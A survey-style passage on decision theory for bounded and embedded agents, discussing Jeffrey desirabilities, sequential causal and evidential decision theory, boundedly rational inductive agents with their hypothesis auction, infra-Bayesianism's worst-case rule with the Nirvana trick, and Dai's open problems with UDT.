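Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, looks for axioms that suit an agent with limited computing power. He argues against the view that a program could compute utility from a complete physical description of the world. In his example, an agent gets a utility of 10 if she ever pushes a button and −10 if she never does. Her history can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day she pushes it and a 0 for every other day. A program can read only finitely many digits before it stops, so it cannot tell an endless string of zeros from a history in which she pushes the button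 later. Therefore no program can compute her utility.

Jeffrey's theory assigns a desirability to each proposition, so she does not need to evaluate a complete history. Suppose she gives probability 1/4 to pushing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, and 1/2 to never pushing it. Her expected utility is then 0. If day 1 passes without a push, the probability that she will ever push falls to 1/3 and her expected utility to about −3.3. If day 2 also passes without a push, they fall to 1/5 and −6. She can continue this calculation for any number of days. Pushing the button now is worth 10, so she pushes it immediately.

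Demski prefers to replace the axioms of Jeffrey and Bolker with logical induction. The agent could then revise her expectations in any way that efficient traders cannot exploit. He concedes that if delay brought some benefit, such an agent might forever put off pushing the button. A logical inductor need not reach correct beliefs about whether a process will ever stop, so she could remain fairly confident that she would push it one day.

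Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, complained in a review of the post that Demski had not written down the framework precisely. She also gave a counterexample to his claim that desirabilities stay easy to compute. Suppose someone chooses a program at random by flipping coins, and the button gets pushed on day n if the program stops after n steps. The probability of any finite stretch of this history is computable, but the probability that the button ever gets pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. An agent could approach it from below by running more programs for longer, but could not know how close the estimate was. Demski's proposal therefore has axioms in one version and a computable way of revising beliefs in the other, but no theorem that connects them.

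### Acting repeatedly in a world that contains the agent

An agent who acts many times can learn about the world from her own acts, including acts she has only planned. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give exact definitions for this case. The world has a hidden state, such as the contents of Newcomb's box, which may influence both what the agent does and what she observes. At each step she takes an action a and receives an observation e with utility u(e), and this continues for a fixed lifetime. Her model μ gives probabilities to the hidden state, to her own actions and to her observations. After a history h, the value of taking action a is

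V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | ...) × (u(e) + V(h, a, e)), summed over all observations e,

where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with her policy after observing e. The theories differ in what replaces the dots:

- Action-evidential: the history h and the action a.
- Policy-evidential: h, a and everything the agent plans to do afterwards.
- Causal: h and do(a), where Pearl's operator sets the action without changing the probability of the hidden state.

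Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory has no separate policy version. Setting a future action by intervention gives the agent no evidence about the hidden state, so it does not change the probability of her next observation.

The two evidential versions give different answers in a variant of the smoking lesion problem. Half of all agents carry a parasite that will lower their utility by 10. A doctor can remove it, but the treatment lowers utility by 4. Among agents who do not see the doctor, all the healthy ones and a fifth of the infected ones meet a kitten. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit of utility, but 80% of infected agents pet it and only 20% of healthy ones do.

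Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone. If the action-evidential agent stays away from the doctor, she has a 0.4 chance of being infected and meeting no kitten, and a 0.6 chance of meeting one. If she meets the kitten and leaves it alone, her chance of infection is only 1/21. She therefore values staying away at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, and pays the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already treats her plan to leave a kitten alone as evidence that she is healthy, so she values staying away at about −3.5 and does not go to the doctor.

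Her verdict depends on a detail that ought to be irrelevant. Agents who meet no kitten still have to choose "yes" or "no" at the second step, although the choice has no effect, and the model gives each answer a probability of 1/2. Since her policy includes saying "no" there, conditioning on that policy halves the weight of the cases in which she is infected and meets no kitten. If the model made everyone in that position say "no", she would value staying away at about −5.1 and would go to the doctor.

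The definitions are precise enough that Everitt and colleagues wrote a program for each theory. But the modeller must supply the agent's beliefs about her own actions and give every action a positive probability. The second requirement prevents division by zero by excluding an agent who has proved what she will do. The modeller must also decide what belongs in the hidden state. If the modeller merges "the box is full" and "the box is empty" into one state and treats the contents as chance, the probability of every action and payoff stays the same and the evidential agents act as before, but the causal agent now takes one box. Everitt and colleagues call the lack of a general rule for choosing the hidden state an open problem. They also offer no axioms on preference.

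Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by winnings and find that each does badly on some problem. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The causal agent signs, takes one box and ends with $700,000, while the evidential agents refuse and average $990,000. In another variant, she may look into the opaque box before choosing. The evidential agents prefer not to, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. Everitt and colleagues add that the agents they model are not fully part of their environments. If such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own source code, the causal graph omits the logical connection between the two choices.

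### A criterion based on kept promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid the need for such a graph by defining rewards only for options the agent takes. They motivate this with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which one option pays 1/2 for certain and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent who knows every mathematical truth knows which option it will choose, and therefore that the other one is better, so no such agent can always choose the better option.

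Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and attaches a number to it, which Oesterheld and colleagues call its promise. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a given set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

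- No overestimation: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommends. The total by which the rewards in those tests fell short of the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a fixed sum x, which alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, or a bet that pays the value of a different remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises x. Its promise always holds, so the agent's estimate can fall below x in only finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis does better than it promises, and the estimate cannot keep falling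 below 0.49. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the other half. Because it may not overestimate, it must actually earn an average of at least 0.55, which requires taking the bet in nearly every round where x is 0.4 and the fixed sum in nearly every round where x is 0.6. The condition on estimates thus constrains the agent's choices, although neither condition mentions probability or preference.

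In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that recommends the certain 1/2 and promises 1/2 always keeps its promise, so a BRIA learns to take the 1/2. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and rewards scaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, a hypothesis can recommend one-boxing, promise 0.999 and always keep its promise. Two-boxing brings the agent only about 0.001 whenever it tries it, so it learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally agree with EDT in such problems. BRIAs don't need the conditional probabilities that EDT uses there, and the paper's authors say they know of no formal account in the philosophical literature of how to assign them.

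### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions for any list of computable hypotheses that a program can generate. The program holds an auction in each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its own estimate.
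3. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In round n, for example, hypothesis number i on the list could receive 1/(n × i²).

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money when it wins, until it can no longer outbid the others. But its allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so it keeps getting more chances. If it still promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, it must have lost all those allowances in tests, which is what coverage requires. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards in total by no more than the total allowance. In the example, this allowance is about 24 over the first million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round.

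Allowances that shrink more slowly let the agent follow good advice sooner but also let it overestimate more. In the example, hypothesis number 10 needs about 10⁴³ rounds to accumulate 1 from allowances alone, and the agent may ignore its good advice for that long. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) shortens this to about 2,600 rounds, but the agent may then overestimate by an average of 0.003 over the first million rounds. The theorem accepts both schedules and any order of hypotheses. These choices have much of the effect that a prior has in other theories, and the criterion does not determine them.

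The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option.

### What the criterion leaves out

Machine learning researchers often judge an agent that learns from repeated choices by its regret, the difference between its reward and the reward the best alternative would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem to show why they don't judge agents this way. An agent takes one box with probability p. One-boxing gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box gets 0.75, but it has a regret of 0.25 because two-boxing would have given 1. An agent that always takes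 both boxes gets 0.25 and has no regret. Minimizing regret in this problem therefore leads to the lowest possible reward.

Leaving the rewards of untaken options undefined is not neutral between CDT and EDT, because CDT requires the agent to compare those rewards. Regret also depends on them, and it measures exactly what causal decision theorists say one-boxers give up.

The criterion also allows two BRIAs that play each other repeatedly to settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the reward in the current round. But they can also learn to defect in 99 rounds out of 100. The proof constructs agents that test defection only when the other player also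 defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1.5 then gets only 1 in every test, so the tests discredit it. The criterion allows this because it does not specify when the agent must run its tests.

By the philosophers' standard, Oesterheld and colleagues have stated exact conditions and proved what follows from them, but the conditions apply to a record of results rather than to preferences between acts. They also do not determine what an agent should do in a decision it faces only once, such as Bomb, because a BRIA may do anything for any finite number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues settle for guarantees in the limit because they hold that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on every problem.

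Other theories of limited reasoners make different compromises. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask which program would do best of all those a given machine could run. This standard applies to a particular machine, but finding the program is hard in general. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that many attempts to axiomatize limited reasoning still require the agent to describe unfinished computations with probabilities. A BRIA has no probabilities, so it avoids the problem of logical omniscience that comes with them, but its estimates need not respect logical relations as a logical inductor's prices do. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could require this.

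### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, keeps probabilities but gives up the single prior. It starts from the fact that a world containing an agent is more complicated than the agent, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe it completely. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. "Every other digit is 0", for example, corresponds to the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever they imply about the remaining digits. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes the theory's basic objects as generalizations of credal sets, which are used in the theory of imprecise probability.

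The worst-case rule allows Kosoy and Appel to represent a predictor without adding an arrow from the agent's choice to the prediction. They list one environment for each policy that the predictor might have attributed to the agent. They then add a rule that if the agent ever acts against the policy written into her environment, she gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this gives:

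| | Environment that assumes one-boxing | Environment that assumes two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. The worst case is never an environment based on a policy other than hers, so she chooses as if her policy determined the prediction. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, the finite entries become $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and she still takes one box.

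The theory also has an update rule under which the agent continues to follow the policy she chose at the start. In one of Kosoy and Appel's examples, the agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". She is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which. In the first, she gets 1 if her word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, she gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever she says. If it lands heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Her best policy is always to say "tails", which is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Matching the coin is worth 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is lower.

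If the coin lands heads and she looks only at what can still happen, the two words seem equally good, since each pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. To recover her original preference, she has to remember what she could have expected from the other side of the coin, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts gives "heads" a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0.5. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach to each distribution a number for the expected utility of the branches that did not happen.

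On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, including Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging. Her claim holds for the mugging. After the coin lands heads, the agent still counts the $10,100 it would have had on tails if the predictor expected it to pay, so paying has a worst-case expected value of $5,050 and refusing has one of $100.

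These answers depend on which environments are on the list. Whoever writes the list has to decide that a mismatch between the agent's policy and a simulation of her leads to Nirvana, while a mismatch between her choice and the prediction from her eye colour does not. This is the question about subjunctive dependence again, but once it is answered, the results can be calculated exactly. Infinite rewards also force the agent to use deterministic policies. Kosoy and Appel describe a variant with finite rewards that fits better with learning theory but covers fewer decision problems. In a later note on the post, one of them wrote that the Nirvana trick no longer looked like a hack and followed from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

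Schwarz asks which norms of preference FDT's defenders reject. The same question has a clear answer for infra-Bayesianism, whose worst-case rule violates Savage's P2, as a famous example by Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent who uses the worst case prefers a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3, to a bet on black, which might have no chance of winning. But she also prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on "red or yellow", which might win with probability only 1/3. The second pair of bets differs from the first only because each bet now also pays on yellow, so P2 forbids the reversal. Some philosophers consider these preferences reasonable, so the violation need not be fatal, but they would expect an argument for it.

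The theory is hard to learn. Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their first series of posts as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete. They direct readers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Research continues, and *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* appeared in April 2025.

### Dai's list of unsolved problems

Fourteen years after proposing UDT, Dai wrote that he was not sure it was "even on the right track". Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggested that MIRI might have attracted more interest from philosophers if it had presented this line of work as revealing new puzzles rather than as a clear advance. He listed seven problems and knew of no definitive solution to any of them. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

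UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and work out mathematically how its choices relate to those of others, which people cannot do. The BRIA of Oesterheld and colleagues needs to know only its own past choices and rewards. UDT also has the problem of defining what would follow if one's program returned something else. A BRIA needs no such definition, and infra-Bayesianism uses a list of environments instead. But a BRIA's long-run guarantees don't help a person who meets an unfamiliar predictor for the first time, and to use infra-Bayesianism she would have to write the list herself.

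Two of Dai's problems concern values. First, UDT's utility function cannot express the kind of selfishness that came up in Bomb, which people seem to have. Second, UDT treats different ways of reasoning about which observer one is, or about one's own existence, as different preferences, and Dai asks where those preferences come from. Everitt and colleagues, Oesterheld and colleagues, and Kosoy and Appel's introduction all take utilities or rewards as given, so they address neither problem.

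The remaining problems, including the commitment races Dai mentions, are about other agents. The human who writes 9 against an excellent predictor gains by committing before she has thought about what the predictor will do. If everyone sees this, everyone has a reason to commit before thinking. An agent that was updateless about the conclusions of its own reasoning might not have this incentive, but nobody has shown how to build one.

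Dai's other puzzle about games concerns a population of agents who meet in pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's decision theories. Suppose that 90% follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, with the payoffs used above. The UDT agents cooperate, since they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by cooperating and would get only 1 if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so none of them would want to switch. If the proportions are reversed, UDT agents who cooperated would average 0.2, so they defect, and everyone gets 1. UDT agents never average more than CDT agents in this setting, whichever group is larger.
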